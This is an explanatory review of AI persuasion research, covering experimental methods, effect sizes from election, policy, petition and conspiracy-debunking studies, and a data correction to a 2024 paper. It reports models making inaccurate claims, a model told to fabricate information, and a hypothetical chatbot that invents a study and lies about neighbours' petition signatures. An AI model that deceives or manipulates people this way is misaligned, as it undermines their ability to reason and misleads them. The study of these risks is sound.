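# From single AI conversations to population-level influence: what persuasion experiments show about cumulative effects

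## What a persuasion experiment measures and what cumulative influence means

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through AI-generated text, speech or images. Most research now focuses on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can hold a conversation and answer a user's objections. Political scientists and psychologists, who had studied advertisements, leaflets and doorstep canvassers for decades, applied their main tool, the randomised experiment, to chatbots. A typical study tests whether people who have just talked to a model that argues for a policy agree with that policy more than they otherwise would.

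Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems every week. Could many such conversations, over months or years, change the views of a whole population? A persuasion experiment does not answer this directly, because it estimates a different quantity from cumulative influence on a population.

### The randomised survey experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed what has become the standard procedure. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged across three questions to reduce noise. Software then randomly assigned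 some participants to talk with a human and others to talk with a language model, which was instructed to argue for the statement, mainly by supplying facts and evidence. The conversations ran for two to ten turns, each consisting of a participant's message and a reply, and their median length was 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again.

The difference between the two ratings may include changes that persuasion didn't cause. People may reconsider a question after being asked it, answer carelessly the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. So another randomly chosen group talks to an AI about a neutral subject and rates the policy twice like everyone else. This group is called an active control because its members also chat with an AI, so any effect of chatting itself is present in both groups. The control doesn't fully account for guessing, because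 someone who has just read ten minutes of argument for a road toll can work out what the study is about, while someone who chatted about a neutral subject probably cannot.

Persuasion experiments use different control groups, and the choice changes what the result means. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed their control group a video on an unrelated subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave theirs information cards that favoured one side. The second study therefore measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test than a comparison with an unrelated video. Because of this difference, two studies can report different effects for equally persuasive models.

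### Average and standardised effects

For any one participant there are two possible second ratings, the one that would follow a persuasive conversation and the one that would follow a neutral conversation. Only one of them ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on an individual. Random assignment gets round this by making the two groups alike on average before the conversations begin. The difference between their means afterwards then estimates the average treatment effect (ATE):

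ATE = mean second rating in the persuasion group − mean second rating in the control group

In an example with eight participants, far too few for a real study, the four in the persuasion group start at 30, 38, 42 and 50 and finish at 35, 50, 58 and 65. Their mean rises from 40 to 52. The four in the control group start at 30, 36, 42 and 52 and finish at 30, 40, 44 and 54, so their mean rises from 40 to 42. The ATE is 52 − 42 = 10 points. Using only the persuasion group would give an estimate of 12 points, including two that came from being asked twice.

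In practice researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression that includes the first rating:

second rating = a + τ × (1 for persuasion, 0 for control) + b × first rating + error

Here τ is the ATE. The term for the first rating accounts for where people started, which makes the estimate of τ more precise and corrects for any chance difference between the groups at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues also included terms for the policy issue and for the number of conversations a participant had already held, since many took part more than once.

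An average treatment effect (ATE) of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. These two cases would lead to very different forecasts of votes or of public pressure on a government.

Scales differ too. Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement, and one step on it is plainly not one step on a scale of 0 to 100. To compare such studies, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their mean:

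standardised effect = ATE ÷ standard deviation

Multiplying a standardised effect by the standard deviation converts it back to points. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an effect of 0.36 standard deviations for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of, for illustration, 28 points, this effect would be 0.36 × 28, or about 10 points. On an issue where people largely agree, the standard deviation might be 20 points, and the same effect would be about 7 points.

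Some studies also reduce the outcome to yes or no and report the change in the percentage of people who support the policy. These percentage points are not interchangeable with points on the rating scale. A ten-point average shift moves a large share of participants into support if many of them start just below the middle of the scale, but it may move hardly anyone into support if most start near zero.

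Whatever the unit, the ATE describes people who agreed to take part, saw the argument because they were paid to, and answered minutes later. Chen and colleagues explain why the payment matters using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which can only happen afterward. Campaigns spend heavily to get people to receive their messages, whereas a survey experiment guarantees that participants do, so it measures only acceptance. The timing is easier to fix, because researchers can recontact the same participants weeks or months later and compare the groups again. If the effect was 10 points at first and is 3 points at recontact, retention is 30%.

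### Cumulative influence

Cumulative influence is the net change in a population's views that many AI exposures produce over time, compared with a world without them. As a formula it looks much like the ATE:

cumulative influence = average view in the population with the AI exposures − average view in the same population, at the same date, without them

Despite the resemblance, cumulative influence is an average over everyone, including people who never discuss politics with a chatbot. It covers any number of exposures, on any schedule, some of them on opposite sides of the question. No one can observe what opinion would have been without those exposures. Comparing opinion before and after chatbots doesn't solve this problem, because wars, prices and elections also change opinion in the meantime.

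Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the right baseline for judging chatbots' effect on society is "whatever people would have been doing otherwise". That is seldom a neutral chat with an AI. Suppose a campaign replaces an advertisement that would have shifted a voter by 4 points with a chatbot that shifts the same voter by 10. The chatbot has added 6 points. If the voter would otherwise have seen no political message, it would have added the full 10. If the voter would otherwise have talked to a persuasive friend on the same side, it might have added nothing or even lost the campaign support. An experiment with an active control would correctly measure 10 points in every case, because it compares the chatbot with the control rather than with what the voter would otherwise have done. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this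 limit in their own results. They write that researchers need to know whether, for whom and how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion before they can get from an effect per conversation to a net effect on society.

The analysis of a randomised experiment also relies on the assumption that what happens to one participant does not affect another's answers. This is nearly true for strangers recruited online, but false in a population of families, colleagues and group chats, where part of any cumulative influence might be spillover, meaning effects on people who never spoke to the AI.

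### Persuasion and manipulation

Neither quantity shows whether the influence was objectionable. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), but does not count manipulation as a kind of persuasion, which Simon describes as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

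Two participants might both rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" at 45. The model tells the first what happened to traffic and bus times in a city that introduced such a charge, says where the figures come from, and concedes that some shopkeepers lost trade. For the second, it invents a study of child deaths near the participant's home and falsely adds that nearly all the neighbours have already signed a petition. Both participants finish at 55. The attitude shift is 10 points in each case, so a researcher would have to read the transcripts to tell the conversations apart.

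Akbulut and colleagues call the change in beliefs and behaviour in their experiments "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it may reflect both honest and manipulative arguments. They count manipulative tactics in the model's messages separately. This approach rests on a distinction between two harms. Process harm is the wrong done to a person whose reasoning someone tries to subvert, and it occurs even if the attempt fails to change the person's rating. Outcome harm occurs when the person changes a belief or decision to their own detriment. A large effect can occur without process harm. Tappin gives the example of a chatbot that uses accurate evidence and reasonable arguments to lead voters to switch parties, which is not obviously harmful.

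Real conversations often fall between the road-toll examples. A model instructed to argue for one side may make no false claims and still leave out everything inconvenient, as human advocates do daily. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence by more than 100 experts. This disagreement affects counts of manipulative conversations but not the measurement of shifts.

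### The argument from experiment to population

Writers often cross from the experimental effect to cumulative influence in a single sentence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which reports an experiment on moral judgement, is an example: since billions of people increasingly rely on chatbots, the paper's discussion runs, "even subtle effects can lead to large accumulative changes with time". They can, but only if several other things are true. Written out, the argument has five premises:

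1. One conversation with an AI system shifts a person's attitudes.
2. Part of the shift lasts.
3. Further conversations add to it.
4. Many people meet such conversations outside experiments.
5. The shifts spread from person to person or point the same way, rather than cancelling.

The argument concludes from these premises that AI conversations can move a population's views substantially. Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how the same experimental result is compatible with very different effects on a population. Suppose a conversation shifts attitudes by 10 points, of which 3 remain some months later. If one adult in twenty has a single such conversation, all on the same side of the issue, the population average moves by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points, far too little for an ordinary opinion poll to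 detect. If half of all adults have ten such conversations each, and the remaining effects add up in full, the average moves by 0.5 × 10 × 3 = 15 points.

Experimenters can test most directly the claim that one conversation shifts attitudes. Even if an experiment finds a shift, participants may have changed their answers without changing their minds, or people may resist persuasion more when something is at stake. Bengio and colleagues observe that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a laboratory.

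How long a shift in opinion must last to matter depends on the outcome being studied. A shift that disappears within two weeks could still swing a vote held the next day, but it will have little effect on a country's opinions about immigration ten years later.

Repeated conversations might *sustain* an effect by restoring what had faded since the last one, or *compound* it by moving the person further than before. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work. Returns might be expected to diminish, because the model has fewer new arguments to offer the second time and the people who were easiest to persuade have already shifted their views.

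Cumulative influence also depends on reach, the share of a population that encounters the persuasion and pays attention to it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political advertising, misinformation and AI propaganda, states the general point in its title. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reporting an earlier set of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, wrote that it was unclear how far people would keep seeking political discussions with an AI outside a survey. That doubt applies mainly to overt persuasion, where the purpose of the conversation is obvious and a bored or hostile user can leave. Covert persuasion, where a chatbot slips its arguments into ordinary use, doesn't need a willing audience, but the subject still has to come up.

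Shifts in opinion can cancel out across a population. If rival campaigns deploy equally persuasive chatbots to similar audiences, a million people may move up by 3 points and another million down by 3, leaving the average unchanged. Shifts are more likely to go in the same direction when many people use the same few models and those models lean the same way, or when developers decide which positions their models will argue for and which they will refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues single out this control by developers as a source of power. Even when the average doesn't change, the population can become more divided. If the people who move up were already supporters and the people who move down were already opponents, the two camps end up 6 points further apart.

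## How far one AI conversation shifts attitudes

Four large sets of experiments run between 2024 and 2026 provide evidence that a single conversation with an AI system shifts attitudes. The shift was about 3 points for Americans choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, around 10 for British participants on policy questions, and up to about 20 for some groups of voters on a state ballot measure. Any estimate of cumulative influence therefore depends on which opinions it covers.

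### Conversations and written messages

The broadest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants across three experiments with UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. A reading note on the published version gives 42,357, so the larger figure probably includes people who took part more than once. Nineteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argued for 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants had to stay for two turns to collect a fixed fee and could then stop, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

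Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. In the accepted manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a message written by GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points and that a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 points more. They describe these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. For both models, the message, which takes about a minute to read, had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

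Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. On controversial American issues, messages that drew people into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their finding contrasts with those of recent smaller studies. If the gain from conversation is only about 3 points, a smaller experiment could easily miss it.

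### Training, prompts and personalisation

Larger models were more persuasive when everything else was equal. *Levers* found that among models trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a further 1.83 points of attitude change. The relationship disappeared among commercial models, apparently because their developers post-train them differently. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it answers. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, shifted attitudes by 8.6 and 11.8 points. An ordinary update can therefore make a chatbot about a third more persuasive, whether or not its developer intends that.

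The team also trained models to persuade. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made no significant difference. It worked better to add a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

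Tailoring arguments to what the persuader knows about the listener, often the focus of public worry about AI persuasion, added little in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave models each participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on data that included age, gender and party. This personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. A mass campaign that knows nothing about its audience would therefore lose little persuasive effect.

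When the researchers combined the most effective model, prompt and training, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These figures, the highest in the study, describe people who had set aside time for a survey. Participants continued for seven turns, more than the minimum required, and the researchers regard this as a sign of engagement. But the participants were paid and had signed up for the task.

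### Elections and firmly held opinions

Few people have a settled opinion on each of 707 policy positions. The researchers chose ten of the positions for their moderate initial support, so that ratings could move in either direction. A participant who had hardly thought about an issue before may easily shift by 10 points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) ran a harder test, on preferences between presidential candidates, with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. Participants rated their preference from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump, named the policy or personal trait that mattered most to them, and explained their views in writing. The researchers put these answers into the instructions of a model, which then argued for Harris or for Trump over three rounds, searching the web where that seemed useful. The study had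 no neutral group, so the main comparison is between people who heard the case for Harris and people who heard the case for Trump.

Preferences moved by about 3 points, according to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article. Another referee objected that a shift from 100 to 98 has no consequences for the participant and changes no vote. The authors replied with results from a separate question about how people would vote that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 percentage points higher after the pro-Trump one. The models also raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. Instructing the models to discourage the other side's supporters from voting had no detectable effect.

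The effects were several times larger elsewhere. In an experiment with 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election, Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Carney conversation raised stated votes for Mark Carney's party by 8.4 percentage points compared with the opposing conversation, and the corresponding effect for Pierre Poilievre's party was 9.8 points. In Poland's presidential election, the effects were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was between 10 and 23 points depending on participants' starting views, though only about 50 strong opponents talked to the persuasive model and 49 to a control.

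Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts changed little. This fits their finding that, across their experiments, people who were more involved in politics changed their attitudes less. Those people still changed somewhat, so weakly held opinions can't account for the whole effect. Even so, the American figure is a better guide to what would happen with a famous candidate in a polarised country, while the larger figures are a better guide to a referendum on an unfamiliar subject.

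A referee also suggested that people who join survey panels and agree to chat with an AI may be unusually open to its arguments. The authors agreed and added to the article that such people may show larger effects than those who would not opt in. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because everyone in every group had opted in.

Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Nature Asia (2025) says the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the article's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. This wording makes the aim less obvious, at least at the start.

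In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues give the strongest reply to the concern that participants change their ratings to please researchers. They argue that this motive is hard to reconcile with effects that were still detectable months later. Comparing persuasive conversations with each other is also safer than comparing them with a neutral chat. Participants can guess the purpose as easily from a case built on facts as from one built on stories, so guessing should raise both ratings by a similar amount. It could therefore inflate the 10-point effect without creating the differences between prompts.

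### Advertisements and expert persuaders

A chatbot's effect on attitudes is easier to interpret when compared with the effects of existing campaign methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, four models argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. Some participants in the immigration group instead watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. The main outcome was whether participants supported the position at all.

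Conversation with the chatbots raised support on immigration by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted it to resemble the new sample. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, but only the immigration comparison took place within one randomised experiment.

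The second experiment, in November 2025, added Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 and had each model argue against the participant's own opinion. It had no advertisement group, so the direct evidence that frontier models outperform advertisements comes from the four models in the first experiment, which included Grok 4. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. In the earlier study, an older Claude model had done no better than campaign advertisements, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models.

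A chatbot's advantage per person reached may not hold per minute of attention. The median conversation in the first experiment contained 614 words from the model, which take two or three minutes to read, and participants also had to type replies. The video produced two thirds of the chatbot's effect in a minute or less.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with human debaters. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and the models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. To give the humans a fair chance, Hackenburg and colleagues offered them prizes of up to £1,000 and let them choose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best.

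| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift against control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Prolific workers without preparation | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm, with a week's notice | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international contests, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
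| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters after about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructed to persuade with facts and evidence | About 13 |

The AI's lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 points in the main analysis, which pools the AI's results from three studies, and 6.0 points when only the AI's results from the debaters' own study are used. A coaching tool then let the debaters talk to the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points.

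All of these exchanges took place in writing, between strangers. The authors limit their conclusion to such exchanges and note that messages from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective. A canvasser may also be more persuasive in person than in writing.

### The volume of information

The clearest clue to why AI persuades so well comes from the expert study, which suggests that the length and speed of its replies matter. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

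The proposed explanation is information density, defined as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the slowed AI about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned a similar amount less, while their ratings of its empathy and how enjoyable it was were lower by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasive effect.

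Slowing the AI changed its speed, its length and its claims together, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the claims. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-regarded techniques did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experience. On average, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of attitude change.

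Each additional claim probably adds less persuasion as the number of claims grows. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the slowed one. At 0.30 points per claim, the gap between them would be 7.5 points, but it was actually 4.2. This is only a rough check because the samples and models differed, but it suggests that a chatbot with 200 facts available would not be five times as persuasive as one with 40.

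Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by forbidding the model to use them. In Canada, intended votes for Poilievre's party rose by 7.2 percentage points after a normal conversation, but by only 2.5 when the model had to avoid facts and evidence. Removing facts also weakened the shift in candidate preference in Poland, whereas removing personalisation did not. A referee called the no-facts instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned rationality and critical thinking. The model may have persuaded less simply because it argued badly, so the experiment probably overstates how much the facts themselves contribute.

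Chen and colleagues found a more direct exception when they reused the facts-and-evidence instruction from the *Levers* study word for word. Across all four models in their first experiment, it made no clear difference, and with GPT-4.1 it reduced the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Newer models may already use plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade, which would leave the instruction little to add, but that would not explain why the effect fell with GPT-4.1.

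If volume does matter, the reason is still unclear. Each claim might add a little weight. More claims might raise the chance that one of them convinces a particular person. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The expert study's data fit all three explanations. The explanations have different implications for repeated exposure, because a second conversation would need new claims only if people weigh the claims they hear.

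### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Models that produce more claims also tend to produce more false ones. An automated fact-checker with web access rated 81% of the claims in the *Levers* conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

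To test whether false claims help persuade people or are just a by-product of making so many claims, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to fabricate information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction, a difference within the range of chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The American election experiment had a similar result, with the pro-Trump model less accurate than the pro-Harris model and no more effective. David Rand, a co-author of both studies, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth".

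Inaccurate claims don't appear to be much less persuasive than accurate ones. In the expert study, both were associated with persuasion about as strongly, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These are associations, since the study did not randomly assign the accuracy of individual claims.

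Claims marked "inaccurate" also include misleading ones, not just fabrications. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a model credited economic growth during Trump's presidency to his competence. The automated checker marked the claim as inaccurate because it left out growth that had begun under Barack Obama. Many people would call that ordinary political spin. Still, if audiences cannot filter out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion depends on the people who train and instruct the models.

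### From attitudes to actions

The evidence so far concerns the attitudes people report, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. Across two studies with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. Both studies used an active control.

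The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition, by 8 pence on average in the first study. Despite the large increase in signing, agreement with the petition rose only modestly in the second study, by 0.15 standard deviations, which would be about 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 28.

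The expert study also measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants, by text, to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, though it also persuaded more people to give something.

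These results make it less likely that people merely report a change to please the researchers, since a donation costs them money and a signature brings them emails. But giving up 20 pence of an unexpected bonus is a much smaller step than changing a vote or refusing a vaccine, and the petition study says that researchers still need to test higher-stakes behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first petition study, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The facts-and-evidence strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, but it still raised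 signing by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

The evidence that there is no correlation at all is weak. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. All the strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which leaves little variation to correlate with attitudes. The figures also don't show that a person's attitudes and actions are unrelated, because each data point is a group average.

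More likely, the conversations affected supporters and non-supporters in different ways. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Information can persuade sceptics. Supporters have little room to agree more, but they may never have got round to acting and may need only a prompt and a plan to do so.

If effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated across methods, ranking models or prompts by attitude shift does little to predict which would bring in the most signatures, donations or votes. A safety test that measured only attitudes could pass a chatbot that is very good at mobilising people who already agree, or flag one that changes people's attitude ratings but not their behaviour.

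The distinction between attitudes and actions also matters when extrapolating from one conversation to a whole population. A shift in attitude can add to later shifts only if it lasts or is renewed, whereas a signature or donation still counts after the attitude behind it has faded. AI could therefore influence politics by prompting many small actions, even if opinion polls barely moved.

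## How durable the reduction in conspiracy beliefs is

The best-known evidence that an AI conversation can have a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in *Science* in September 2024. It reported that about eight minutes of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo cut belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect was as large two months later. The researchers have since had to correct their data, and a later study by some of them found that the effect faded noticeably more.

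### The 2024 experiments

The participants were American adults recruited online. Each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more, so everyone in the analysis began either undecided or believing the theory.

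Software then randomly assigned each participant to talk to the model about either their theory or a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. For the first group, the model was given the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and told to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. Someone who cited a particular video as evidence that the 2020 US election was stolen could therefore get an answer about that video, not just a general defence of the count. The conversation lasted three rounds, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. Afterwards, everyone rated the same sentence again.

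In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. About 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Study 2, which used slightly different questions, found an effect of 12.3 points. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved less, by 5.8 points. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

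The sentence that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited, so a lower rating might have meant that they doubted the evidence but still believed the theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by having the model leave the evidence out of the sentence for some participants. Belief fell by 13.3 points with the evidence left out and by 10.9 points with the standard sentence, a difference that could be due to chance.

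The title's claim of durability comes from Study 1 alone. The article's methods section and its public data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), list both follow-ups under that study. Of its 774 participants, 631 answered again after 10 days and 529 after two months. A little over 300 of those 529 had discussed their conspiracy theory with the model. The abstract's total of 2,190 believers includes everyone in Study 2, whom the researchers did not recontact.

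Among participants who returned for the two-month survey, belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation, with an estimated change of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31). The data are compatible with a loss of about 2 points, but not with the loss of half the effect. Average belief in other popular conspiracy theories, which the model had not discussed, was 3.1 points lower just after the conversation and still 2.5 points lower at two months.

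About a third of the participants were missing by the two-month survey. When the researchers assumed that people who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points. But they used a missing share of 14%, far below the dropout at two months. A rough version of the same calculation for the two-month survey gives 0.68 × 16.8, or about 11 points. That would still be a large effect, though smaller than the initial one.

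### The expression of concern and the correction

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal evaluates them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce. The authors investigated and found that the article and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

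Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变*, a Chinese news report of 13 June 2026, describes *Science*'s notice as recent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the authors had alerted the journal the month before the notice appeared. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

The participant counts in the accepted manuscript are inconsistent. The abstract gives 2,190 conspiracy believers, but the samples in the methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327. On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues added corrected data to the archive. The screened samples are now 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, for a total of 2,094. Of these, 2,044 have complete belief ratings from before and after the conversation. Because the Study 1 sample is now smaller, the two-month result is probably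 based on slightly fewer than the original 529 people.

The corrected analysis uses ordinary standard errors, as the original code did, although the article said it used robust ones, which allow the spread of answers to differ between participants. It also keeps the original rules about whom to include in the follow-up analysis. The archive's updated abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months. Costello and colleagues call the new tables final but do not say there whether *Science* has accepted the reanalysis or published a correction.

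The evidence for the immediate effect no longer depends on the 2024 data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The two experiments in *Just the Facts* produced similar reductions, including one, using the newer GPT-5.2, of 13.1 points relative to a control group. Durability has much less independent support, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote the later follow-up studies discussed below, and Nyhan's comment did not mention recontacting participants.

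In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) did not reanalyze the disputed data but used separate data from visitors to a public website where anyone can try the debunking chatbot. After the conversation, 61% of the visitors were less certain of the conspiracy theory they had described, 23% had not changed their rating, and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern was complete certainty both before and after. The visitors came by choice, often after reading about the research, and 68% of those who gave a party leaned Democratic. The analysis had no control group and did not follow up with visitors, so it cannot show how much of the change the chatbot caused or whether it lasted.

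### Later follow-ups

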